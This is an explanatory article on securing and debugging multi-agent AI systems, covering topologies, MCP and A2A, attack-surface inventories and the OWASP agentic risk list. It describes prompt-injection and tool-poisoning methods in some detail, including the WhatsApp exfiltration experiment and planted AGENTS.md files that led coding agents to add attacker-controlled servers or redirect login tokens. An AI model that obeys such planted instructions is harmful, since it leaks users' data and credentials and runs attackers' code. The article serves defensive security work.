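# Securing and debugging multi-agent AI systems: the attack surface and the skills the work demands

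## What a multi-agent system is and where its security problem comes from

A multi-agent AI system is software in which two or more AI agents divide a job and act on one another's results. An agent here is a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal, usually by calling tools such as a search engine, a mailbox or a database. Each agent is separately addressable, meaning a message can go to it alone. Developers have built such systems to research markets, review code, sort security alerts and manage orders.

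A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can influence it or take something from it. In conventional software, most of these are places where code accepts input. A multi-agent system's attack surface also includes every piece of text its models read, because a model can mistake that text for an instruction. A single agent has this weakness too.

### How one agent works

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in its developer documentation that the model in this loop evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and repeats until the task is complete.

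The model only produces text. Suppose a user asks when a delivery will arrive. The model writes a request to search the mailbox for the supplier's name. An ordinary program around the model runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the end of the conversation. The model then reads the whole conversation again, emails included, and either requests another search or answers.

The model receives earlier messages and results again on every turn, so the text keeps growing. OpenAI notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust its context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model can handle in one call, input and output combined. The more important consequence for security is that the developer's rules, the user's question and a stranger's email all end up in the same text.

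### Why developers use several agents, and how they connect them

A crowded context window is one reason to split a job among several agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that plans the research and starts several other agents, which search in parallel. Each of these has its own context window and tools, and sends back a condensed result. The lead agent is an orchestrator, which means it divides the task and hands the parts to other agents. A specialist is an agent with one role and the tools for it.

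This arrangement beat a single agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test, using the company's 2025 models. Asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, it found the answers, but the single agent, which searched one step at a time, did not. Much of the gain seems to come from using more tokens. In Anthropic's analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about fifteen times as many. Anthropic also found the design a poor fit for jobs in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another.

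The developer of a multi-agent system has to decide which agents can message which. This pattern is called the system's topology, and three basic forms are common.

In a star, every message passes through one centre, normally the orchestrator. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with this form for most uses. Its weak spot is the orchestrator, which has to notice when one specialist discovers something that another needs, and pass it on. After several such handoffs, the summaries often omit important details.

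In a chain, each agent works on what the previous one produced. In Anthropic's example, one agent classifies a security alert, another investigates it and a third decides on the response. An agent late in the chain may see only what the agent before it wrote down. If the component that routes alerts between stages drops one, the alert goes unhandled without causing a crash.

In a mesh, every agent can reach every other. Anthropic's nearest equivalent is a shared store that all the agents read and write, with no coordinator. The system survives the loss of any one agent, but two agents can keep answering each other's entries indefinitely. A mesh of *n* agents also has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links to watch, so five agents have ten links, compared with four in a star or a chain. The topology therefore affects how many agents a bad message can reach directly.

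### Data, instructions and prompt injection

SQL injection, an older problem, helps show what makes a message bad. An attacker types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because they don't distinguish internally between data and instructions. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

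Prompt injection exploits this. It is text that a model treats as an instruction even though it comes from someone with no right to instruct the model. In direct injection, the attacker types to the model, as when a customer uses a shop's chat window to talk the assistant out of the shop's rules. In indirect injection, the text is in content that the agent reads while working. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may obey it, even though the applicant can only send in a document.

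Developers label which text in a conversation came from the user and which came from a tool, and they train the model to give the user's text more authority. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge who is speaking by how a passage sounds rather than by its label.

Some researchers are trying to build the separation between instructions and data into the model. Normally a token enters a model as the same list of numbers wherever it appears. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to those numbers whenever the token belongs to data, so that the model can distinguish data from instructions starting at its first layer. Averaged across the models tested, the attack success rate, here the share of test prompts on which a planted instruction worked, fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6%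 to 28.1% on another. This improvement required no training on examples of attacks, but it falls well short of the protection a parameterised query provides. The tests used fairly small models and single exchanges, and the method requires the developer to know beforehand which text is data. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security organisation OWASP, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026).

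### What an agent is allowed to do

When a model follows the wrong instruction, the damage depends on what it has permission to do. Three older ideas from computer security help here.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that should not automatically trust each other. In an example from Ye and colleagues, a manager's request to transfer funds is routine, but the same request from a stranger could be catastrophic.

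Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its job needs, as a hotel gives a guest the key to one room.

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them, like a caretaker with a master key who is talked into opening an office for a visitor.

David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but he expects the risk in language models to remain, so he advises using non-AI safeguards to limit what the model can do. He cites a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A company would not let a stranger use its payment tools, so a model reading mail from strangers should not have access to them either.

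Splitting a job among specialist agents seems to fit this rule, since each agent can have its own small set of permissions, but communication between agents may let them get around those limits. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) defines these systems by their delegated authority over tools, shared memory and communication between agents. Delegated authority is permission that one agent uses on behalf of a user or another agent. An agent that cannot make a payment may still be able to ask one that can, and the second agent has to decide from the text of the request whether it is proper.

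### The two common standards: MCP and A2A

Two standards now cover many of these connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic launched in November 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects one independent agent to another. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, give the example of a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. The restaurant's agent uses MCP to read its own stock system and A2A to ask a supplier's agent for a price and a delivery date. An A2A agent publishes an agent card so that other agents can find it. The card describes what the agent can do, how to reach it and what security it requires. The agent that assigns the work follows its progress but, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, does not see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.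 The foundation has hosted both standards since August 2026.

Both standards also draw trust boundaries. In MCP, the main application (the host) runs a separate client for each server (a program that offers tools). Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) requires the host to keep the full conversation to itself and to stop one server from seeing into another. These rules limit which program sees which data, but they do not stop a model from following instructions in the text a server returns.

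The standards have also grown quickly. Olvera (2025), in *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, recounts that Anthropic designed the Model Context Protocol (MCP) only to let Claude's desktop application reach local files and simple tools, and that a system for checking who was connecting came later. By July 2026, the project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

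### An invented example: a company purchasing system

The following system is invented but uses the parts described above. A company uses five agents to buy supplies. They form a star, with the orchestrator at the centre. The specialists reach their tools through MCP, and the orchestrator assigns them work through A2A.

| Agent | Its job | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Divides each purchase into parts and hands them out | The four specialists |
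| Email agent | Reads and sends mail | The company's purchasing mailbox |
| Research agent | Searches the web and reads pages | The open web |
| Records agent | Looks up past orders, contracts and budgets | A document store and an accounts database |
| Payments agent | Pays suppliers | A payment service and a supplier register |

Suppose an employee asks for twenty desk chairs. The orchestrator has the records agent look up the remaining budget and the price the company paid last time. The research agent compares current prices, and the email agent asks two suppliers for quotes. When the quotes arrive, the orchestrator picks one and tells the payments agent whom to pay and how much.

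On paper this follows the principle of least privilege. The email agent, which reads messages from anyone who knows the address, cannot spend money, and the payments agent never opens an email. But the payments agent acts on what the orchestrator writes, and the orchestrator bases that partly on the email agent's summary of a stranger's message. After passing through two agents, the stranger's words look like an instruction from inside the company. To tell the difference, the payments agent would need provenance, a record of where data or an instruction came from and what has changed it since.

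### Attack and malfunction

A multi-agent system can go wrong through an attack, in which someone deliberately gets the agents to do something harmful, or through a malfunction, in which the agents make mistakes on their own and nobody intends any harm.

Multi-agent systems can malfunction for ordinary reasons. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started fifty agents to answer a simple question. When the orchestrator gave only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one agent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Small errors also compound, because a single failed step can send an agent down a different path for the rest of the run. Two runs from the same starting point can differ, so an engineer who repeats the task may not see the fault again.

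From outside, an attack can look just like an ordinary error. If the invented company pays for its chairs and the money goes to the wrong bank account, someone may have planted false details in an email. But the payments agent may also have confused two suppliers with similar names, or the orchestrator may have left the account number out of a summary and then guessed it. In each case, an agent with valid permissions sent a correctly formed request to the payment service, and the bank statement looks the same.

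A clearer instruction may be enough to fix a misunderstanding, but an attacker can reword the message and try again, so the company would also have to restrict what the payments agent accepts.

Telling an attack from a malfunction takes a trace, the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results in one run. Anthropic's engineers needed traces just to diagnose malfunctions. Users complained that the agents were missing obvious information, and until the engineers added tracing they could not tell whether the cause was bad search queries, poor sources or failing tools. David C recommends similar records for catching attackers, possibly including everything the model reads and writes, and advises developers to work out in advance what normal operation looks like. Even then, a series of failed calls to the payment service may come from an attacker still refining an attempt or from an outage.

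## Listing every entry point

Defensive work starts with an inventory, because an engineer can trace an attack only through the parts of a system that someone has recorded. A practical order is agents, tools, message channels, stored state, credentials and the people who approve actions. The fictional purchasing company from the previous section is the worked example.

### Taking the inventory

The inventory starts with the agents. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on multi-agent systems, counts participants by whether others can address them separately, whichever model they run on. By that rule, the invented company has five agents even if they all run on one model, while an agent that drafts, criticises and corrects its own plan is still one agent. The shared model also belongs in the inventory, because agents with the same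 model, prompt or sources may all make the same mistake. Any agent's ability to start new agents belongs there too.

For each tool, the inventory should show whether it brings in text from outside, changes something, or both. Counting operations is better than counting connections, because reading the purchasing mailbox and sending from it may use the same MCP server, but reading brings in strangers' text while sending can leak the company's data. By this count, the invented company has eight tools, two for each specialist. The payments agent, for example, has one tool for making payments and another for looking up and editing suppliers' details in the supplier register.

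A message channel lets one agent send messages to another in one direction. Each direction needs its own entry because the contents differ. For example, the orchestrator sends the email agent a task, and the email agent sends back a summary of what strangers wrote. The inventory should also record whether the receiver can tell who sent a message, where its contents came from and which task it belongs to.

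Stored state is whatever outlasts the message that produced it, such as memories, summaries, plans and files. For each store, the company needs to know who can write to it, who reads it, how long entries last and whether other agents copy them. In the invented company, the document store holds contracts that suppliers wrote, and the records agent may read one of them a year later while handling an unrelated purchase.

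Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let agents use their tools. A list that names only each credential's intended holder can mislead, because copies end up in conversations, memories and tool results. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant with a powerful token for GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. During a handoff, the token leaks to a less privileged orchestrator. An attacker who can only send that orchestrator a request then gets it to delete a private project or make the project public.

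The last entries in the inventory are the people who approve actions. Nguyen and colleagues describe approval screens that hide what the approver is agreeing to. A button labelled "Schedule follow-up emails" may set off five tools, one of which queries a database of 50,000 customer records. When the chain of tools runs across several agents, each screen may show only part of it. People who receive too many requests start approving them unread, and some systems go ahead automatically if nobody answers in time. The inventory needs to include what each approver sees and what happens if nobody answers.

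Even an attentive approver may rely on what an agent reports. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a false entry in an assistant's memory distorts its check of a supplier payment. The assistant tells a finance worker that the payment meets company policy, and the worker approves the fraudulent payment.

### Counting channels and combinations

The number of channels a company has to check grows as it adds agents, at a rate that depends on how the agents are connected. In a mesh of *n* agents, each agent can send to *n* − 1 others, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) one-way channels. This is twice the number of links given earlier, because each link works in both directions. In a star with replies, the centre sends to *n* − 1 specialists and each one replies, which gives 2(*n* − 1) channels. In a one-way chain, every agent except the last sends to the next, which gives *n* − 1.

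| What to count | Formula | Five agents | Six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels in a one-way chain | *n* − 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Channels in a star with replies | 2(*n* − 1) | 8 | 10 |
| Channels in a mesh | *n*(*n* − 1) | 20 | 30 |
| Source-to-action pairs in the invented example | sources × actions | 4 × 4 = 16 | 5 × 5 = 25 |

A new agent adds two channels to a star of any size, but it adds 2*n* to a mesh that already has *n* agents.

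The number of agent-tool pairs to check grows in a similar way when agents share tools. The invented company has 8 pairs if each of its eight tools belongs to one role, and 5 × 8 = 40 if all five agents can use every tool.

The most useful way to count entry points is to pair each source of outside content with each consequential action, because an outsider who can only supply content does harm when that content influences an action. The invented company's four sources are incoming email, web pages, suppliers' documents and the details that suppliers provide for the register. Its four consequential actions are sending an email, requesting a web page (the request itself can carry data out), paying a supplier and editing the register. For each of the 16 pairs, someone has to work out whether text from the source could influence the action, and through which agents.

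In four of the 16 pairs, the influence can stay inside a single agent. An incoming email can affect an outgoing one within the email agent, and one web page can affect which page the research agent requests next. Within the payments agent, a register entry can affect either a payment or a later edit to the register. The other twelve pairs pass through the orchestrator, so a filter there could miss these four. If all five agents shared all eight tools, any one of them could complete all 16 pairs alone, and the company could no longer stop an attack as it passed from one agent to another.

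Suppose the invented company adds a delivery agent, which reads carriers' notices and can reschedule deliveries. This adds one source and one action, so 20% more agents produce 56% more pairs, up from 16 to 25. Of the nine new pairs, four connect carriers' notices to the old actions, four connect the old sources to rescheduling, and only one is entirely within the delivery agent. Testing that agent alone would miss the other eight.

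### Why a count is not a risk score

These numbers measure how much there is to check, not how dangerous the system is. Yang and colleagues argue that the impact of an attack depends on both which agents the attacker can reach and what authority the attacker can reach through them. A mesh of five agents that can only read public web pages has 20 channels but little worth stealing, while the invented company's star has 8 channels that connect a stranger's email to the company's bank account. Yang and colleagues also caution that interaction between agents does not always make a system less secure. The same architecture may raise or lower the risk, depending on the models, protocols and roles.

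One way to find what authority an attacker can reach is to draw the attack route as a graph. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses a graph that starts from something the attacker controls, such as a web page, and ends at a harmful effect, such as a changed file. Each arrow is labelled with the technique and the conditions it needs, and the graph marks where a defence could block the route.

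In the invented company, the route from a stranger's email to a payment works only if the payment service will pay an account number that came from the email. Limiting the service to accounts already in the supplier register blocks this route, even if the attacker has fooled every model along the way. But the payments agent can also edit the register, so the authority to change a supplier's bank details is as useful to an attacker as the authority to pay. The pair to examine most closely is therefore incoming email and register edits.

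Willison offers a simpler screening rule, warning of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can leak data after reading one planted instruction. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a related rule from Meta, under which an agent may have any two of these properties without human approval, but not all three. The invented email agent has all three, because its mailbox holds private correspondence, anyone can write to it, and it can send mail. It is therefore dangerous even though it cannot spend money. Checking each agent separately is not enough, because agents that each have two of the properties can combine them by exchanging messages.

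### Attacker positions and interaction interfaces

Yang and colleagues draw on 197 works to derive a more systematic scheme for describing these routes. It records where an attacker starts, which interfaces the attack crosses and what failure results. They distinguish four starting positions.

An external attacker controls content or services outside the system. In the invented example, this could be a supplier who emails a quote or the owner of a web page. A user-level attacker works through the normal user interface, like a dishonest employee requesting a purchase. A member attacker controls one or more agents, such as the research agent. An infrastructure attacker controls something the agents share, such as the orchestrator, the message router, a data store or the monitoring service. The orchestrator in the example is also an agent, but it counts as infrastructure because every message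 passes through it.

Working through these positions can expose gaps in the inventory. For example, the infrastructure position includes the software that all the agents use to reach their models, which a list of agents and tools can easily omit. Help Net Security reports that a backdoored version of one such package, LiteLLM, was available for three hours in March 2026 and was downloaded nearly 47,000 times. Dozens of agent frameworks use LiteLLM.

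Attackers with the same starting position can have different capabilities. One external attacker may only be able to send a single email, while another controls a real supplier's mail account and can correspond with the email agent for weeks. Yang and colleagues therefore want a threat description to include what the attacker controls, how long that control lasts and which property of the system the defender is trying to protect.

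Their six interfaces are the points where information, decisions or authority cross from one part of the system to another.

| Interface | What happens there | In the invented purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Users, agents, data or messages enter | A supplier's email reaches the email agent |
| Message transfer | Information moves between agents | The email agent sends the orchestrator a summary |
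| State propagation | Stored information affects a later step or another agent | The orchestrator saves the supplier's terms and reuses them |
| Authority transfer and action | An agent delegates or uses a privileged capability | The orchestrator tells the payments agent to pay |
| Collective commitment | Several outputs become one decision | The orchestrator weighs quotes, past prices and web research, then picks a supplier |
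| Detection and intervention | A person or program checks, blocks or repairs something | An employee reviews the payment |

Collective commitment is easy to overlook in a system where agents don't vote. If the research agent gets its price from the supplier's own website, a match with the emailed quote is not independent support. Yang and colleagues warn that shared sources, like shared models, can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

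The scheme draws on 197 works, of which 115 had been peer reviewed or cited at least ten times. Yang and colleagues use the other 82 mainly to show emerging problems. They found much more evidence on how attacks spread and how agents manipulate group decisions than on attacks that exhaust shared resources. They caution that an attack demonstrated in a controlled test may not be common in practice.

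### The OWASP list

Many companies will first learn about these risks from the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which sorts them by type. More than 100 contributors worked on the list, which OWASP (2025) published in December and describes as a starting point.

Four of its entries concern what an attacker can make an agent do: agent goal hijack, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and unexpected code execution. Memory and context poisoning covers false information that the agent keeps or reads, and supply chain vulnerabilities covers compromised tools, models or outside agents. Human-agent trust exploitation covers people who trust an agent too readily. Rogue agents are agents that depart from their intended purpose. The remaining two entries, insecure inter-agent communication and cascading failures, apply most directly to systems with several agents.

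Insecure inter-agent communication lets an attacker forge, alter or replay messages because the agents do not encrypt them, verify the sender or check what the contents mean. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker registers a fake agent using a copy of a genuine agent's description. Other agents accept it and send it coordination messages, and the attacker can then intercept or change privileged instructions. Verifying senders would expose the fake agent, but agents would also need to check the contents of messages to catch a stranger's instruction that the invented company's genuine email agent passes on.

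A cascading failure begins with one fault or malicious event, which the agents amplify by acting on each other's outputs. Sotiropoulos describes a security agent that mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack. Other agents trust the alert and automatically shut down services and isolate parts of the network. An attacker or the agent's own error could cause the false alert. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, lists symptoms including rapid spread, spread from one customer's systems to another's, and feedback loops that repeat unsafe actions. The inventory therefore needs to include which agents act on another agent's output without waiting for a person.

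When Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, they named real incidents for six of the ten entries, but none for these two. Help Net Security reports that OWASP's 2026 review of the field has since tied published vulnerabilities, vendor warnings or breach reports to nearly every category of agentic risk. The review also links prompt injection to six of the ten entries, so a single planted email could fall under several of them.

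### How well existing frameworks cover these systems

OWASP's list is one of many. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security and governance frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems on a three-point scale, expecting an average of at least 2. Coverage was weakest for non-determinism, a system's tendency to behave differently from one run to the next, which averaged 1.231. Data leakage was next at 1.340. Five threats had no coverage in any framework.

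Nguyen and colleagues trace the gaps to assumptions that suit older software. Most of the frameworks are designed for programs that follow a predictable path, stay within fixed trust boundaries, keep no memory between runs and face attacks in a recognisable form.

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, the group behind the Top 10, ranked first overall, with 65.3% coverage, and first for the design phase. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office ranked first for development and operation, so a company may need different frameworks at different stages. To help companies combine frameworks, OWASP's *Resources Library* offers a crosswalk that maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to the controls in established frameworks.

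The 65.3% figure is hard to interpret because Nguyen and colleagues also write that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. A framework that covered less than half of every category could not cover 65.3% of the whole, so the two statements must measure coverage differently. The scores also depend on the list of threats. A generative AI model proposed about 1,700 candidates, and a certified specialist reviewed them. The resulting taxonomy includes threats to ordinary server administration, such as tampering with the checks that report whether a machine is working. A framework can lose points for leaving such threats to other standards. The ranking and the weak areas are therefore more informative than the percentage.

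### What a checklist misses

A category marked as covered may have been tested with only one attack. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares its test attacks with 25 categories from two other OWASP lists. The tests represent 11 categories, partly cover three and omit 11. A category counts as represented if at least one test attack belongs to it, and other variants remain untested.

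Checklists also tend to separate things that are dangerous together. Yang and colleagues cite research in which prompt fragments that look harmless separately become harmful once agents combine them. They also found that changing the routing or agents' roles can affect security even when message content stays the same. In the invented company, the email agent might pass a prompt injection test and the payments agent a permissions review without anyone checking whether an account number from an email can reach a payment, a route that the list of source-to-action pairs includes.

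An inventory also goes out of date. Deployed systems may start new agents, reroute messages and delegate authority while they run. The underlying software changes too. Help Net Security reports that seven of the 53 agentic projects OWASP tracked released updates at least daily, and one averaged a release every eight hours. An update can add a tool or widen a permission without the company using the software having decided on it. The company has to repeat the inventory after each change and compare it with the traces of real runs. If a trace contains a message between two agents with no channel in the inventory, the company has found an entry point that nobody has checked.

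## Checking the tool connections

The inventory for the invented purchasing company lists eight tools, all of which its agents reach through MCP. To check a connection, a reviewer traces it from the configuration entry that names the server to the point where the server's response enters the model's context. At each step, the host application or the model relies on something it cannot easily verify.

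### One connection, step by step

A connection starts with an entry in the host's configuration. The entry for a remote server holds a web address, while the entry for a local server holds a command that the host runs to start the server on the same computer. The host trusts whoever wrote the entry. The reviewer should check who publishes the server, what the command runs and who can edit the configuration, including whether an agent can.

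The host's client for that server then requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool accepts. This exchange doesn't prove that the description is accurate. The reviewer should read the whole description, since some applications don't show it to the user, and look for anything unrelated to the tool's job, such as a mention of email or passwords in the description of a currency converter.

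Under the July 2026 version of the standard, the tool list no longer varies between connections (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A reviewer can therefore compare the lists that two agents received, and any difference needs explaining. But the list can still change over time, and a dishonest server can ignore the rule.

Next, the host puts the descriptions into the model's context, together with those from every other server the agent uses. The model uses them to choose a tool, so it treats them as guidance. The reviewer should check which servers share an agent, because text from one server can affect how the model uses another. In the invented company, the research agent uses the web search tool and a separate payments agent uses the payment service, so the two sets of descriptions never share a context.

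When the model chooses a tool, it writes the inputs and the client sends them to the server. The host relies on the model to include only what the job requires. In Willison's example of how this can fail, a tool that adds two numbers also has a text field, and the tool's description leads the model to fill that field with the contents of a private file. Every input field should therefore have a clear purpose, and the service behind the tool should enforce its own limits, such as which accounts it will pay.

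The July 2026 version also changed how servers track work that takes several calls. The server now issues a handle, a kind of reference code, which the model passes back as an ordinary input. Handles can therefore end up in conversations and traces, so the reviewer should check that one agent cannot open another agent's work just by presenting the handle for that work.

Finally, the server returns a result, which the host adds to the model's context. Even a non-malicious server can return text written by a stranger, as the invented company's mailbox server does. The reviewer should find out who can write the text in a tool's results and what else the agent can do after reading it.

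The first version of the standard, from Model Context Protocol (2024), also advised that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call and that applications should show when an agent is using a tool. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so an application can follow MCP without asking anyone to approve tool calls.

### Instructions in tool descriptions

In April 2025 Invariant Labs, a company that develops security software for agents, drew attention to the second and third steps. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term "tool poisoning" for a tool description that contains instructions to the model. The tool may work as advertised, but its description can do harm by influencing the model as soon as the host loads it.

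A short trial may not reveal the problem. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes instructions that let the agent behave normally until a common phrase, or a certain kind of sensitive data, appears in the conversation.

Reading a tool's description before installation helps only if the description stays the same. A server can supply a harmless description for review and a different one later, which Invariant calls a "rug pull". The new description can also contain instructions about a tool on another server, and the agent may trust that server completely.

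Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that combined all three weaknesses. Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer gave an agent access to two MCP servers. One was a genuine server that read and sent the user's WhatsApp messages. The other, which the researchers controlled, offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day. The user saw a harmless description and approved the tool.

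The second time the researchers' server started, it supplied a new tool description with instructions about sending WhatsApp messages. The application did not ask for approval again. The next message the agent sent went to a number the researchers had chosen and included the user's chat history, which the agent had already read.

The agent never had to call the fact-of-the-day tool, because having the tool's description in its context was enough for the attack to work. The WhatsApp server worked normally and sent the message the agent asked it to send. WhatsApp's encryption didn't protect the messages, because the agent had legitimate access to them. Invariant points out that running the malicious server in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach, would not have helped, because the attack relied only on the model following instructions.

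### Why the approval prompt did not help

Both applications Invariant discusses, the code editor Cursor and Claude Desktop, required the user to confirm every tool call. The user could therefore have stopped the WhatsApp message, but the confirmation box made it look routine. The box showed the name of the trusted WhatsApp tool and identified the recipient only by phone number, which someone who relies on a contact list might not recognise. The message looked like a short greeting because the chat history, in the same field, was out of sight to the right, and the design gave little sign that there was more to read.

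A better confirmation box would show the whole message and match the number to a saved contact. A careful user would then have a fair chance of noticing the leak, but would still have to notice it every time. It would have been more useful for the application to request approval again when the description changed, because the user had approved only the old one.

Invariant's second experiment used no malicious server. The researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent read it while listing recent chats and then leaked the user's contacts. This attack took more work than the first, and the researchers had to adapt their text to the format of the tool's results. They suggest that training may lead models to give less authority to tool results than to tool descriptions, and that results are less prominent in the context.

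This makes tool descriptions more urgent for a reviewer to check than tool results, but results can still be unsafe. The experiments prove that both attacks were possible with the software of April 2025. Invariant gave no success rates, so the experiments don't show how often the attacks would work on a current model.

### Local servers and the host's rights

A local server can do harm without influencing the model. Unless someone restricts it, it runs with the same rights as the host application that started it. On an employee's computer, those rights can include access to the employee's files, saved passwords and keys to other systems.

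In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported a related problem in how hosts start these programs. According to the company's report, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, the problem affected software with more than 150 million downloads and exposed up to an estimated 200,000 servers. The server figure does not count break-ins.

MCP's official software kits run the command in a local server's configuration. OX Security found that they do this in every programming language they support, without checking the command or giving a warning. This causes no trouble when the computer's owner wrote the configuration, but some products let other people supply part of it, who may then be able to choose what the computer runs.

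OX came across the problem in GPT Researcher, a research agent that lets users add a custom local server, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. The researchers then ran commands on six live services with paying customers. They made more than 30 disclosures to software developers, which led to at least ten entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, all rated high or critical.

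Anthropic declined to change the protocol. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that the only word the company put on record was "expected". According to OX, Anthropic considers the design a secure default and leaves it to developers to check what goes into the command. OX replies that 200,000 developers will not all get this right. VentureBeat also gives a technical argument for Anthropic's position, that filtering the commands would either break local connections or move the harmful part somewhere else.

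Abderrahmane Smimite, whose company publishes its own MCP server, thinks the dispute has made the flaw sound broader than it is. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, he calls the report worth reading but says the technical finding is narrower than a casual reader might assume from the headline. Whether a particular installation is in danger depends largely on who can influence its configuration, which the total of 200,000 doesn't measure. The invented company can check its own installation by tracing where each part of every start command comes from. If any part comes from a web form, a document or an agent's output, the company should replace it with a fixed value.

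### Planted instruction files

An agent may also change the configuration itself. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code read an instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, from the folder where they start. Developers use these files to explain how a project works, and the agents follow them by design.

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder that had led a coding agent to try to install a known malicious package. The company's software blocked the installation before any code ran. Nobody knows how the file got there.

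A website could have put it there. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) cites a test by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved such a file without asking and only showed a notification, while Brave asked first. Operating systems require approval before running a downloaded program, but they don't apply that rule to plain text. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder.

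Forever then tested the attack, and Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, inside an isolated virtual machine. The planted file had Codex add a new MCP server to its own settings. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later session would run the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened. OX had described the same route from configuration to command, but here the agent wrote the configuration entry itself.

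The researchers wrote their own file for Claude Code, which led the agent to change a setting so that its requests and the user's login token went to a server the researchers controlled. Claude Code made the change in about 50% of attempts. The researchers also got code to run within the same session about a fifth of the time, according to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026).

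The researchers found Claude much harder to fool, but the 90% and 50% figures can't be compared directly. The Codex figure counts attempts in which a command ran, while the Claude Code figure counts attempts in which the agent saved a setting, and the files also differed. KIberblick notes that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so Forever has a commercial interest in the problem.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research, according to VPNLab's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026), though both advise users to start agents in a project's own folder. Forever sees nothing for the two companies to patch, because the agents did what their developers built them to do. Developers can still restrict such changes. Claude Code normally asks a person before it makes a change like the one in the test, and a host could bar agents from editing its list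 of servers altogether.

Avoiding the Downloads folder blocks only one way to plant these instructions. NVIDIA's AI Red Team found that a compromised software package could plant instructions for Codex in the same kind of file, although an attacker in that position can already run some code. Google Cloud warns that instruction files can spread harmful directions when developers copy them from one project to another, even if the files contain no malicious code. Companies should therefore review changes to these files as they would changes to a program. They should also review instruction files in the folders above a project, because Claude Code can read those too.

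### Comparing the controls

A company can choose among five main controls on the tools its agents use.

| Control | What it stops | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Servers that nobody has reviewed | Review time, and delays for staff who need a new tool | A configuration or trace contains a server that is not on the list |
| Fixed versions | Changes after the review | Slower security fixes, and another review for each update | The current tool list or program differs from the approved copy |
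| Isolation | A server reaching files, networks or other tools it doesn't need | Setup work, and tools that fail when they need something blocked | An unexpected program, file access or network connection |
| Separate credentials | One compromised server using another's access | More keys to issue, renew and cancel | A key turns up in the wrong place or performs an unfamiliar operation |
| Human approval | Actions that the approver can recognise as wrong | Staff time and attention | Staff cannot explain an action that they approved |

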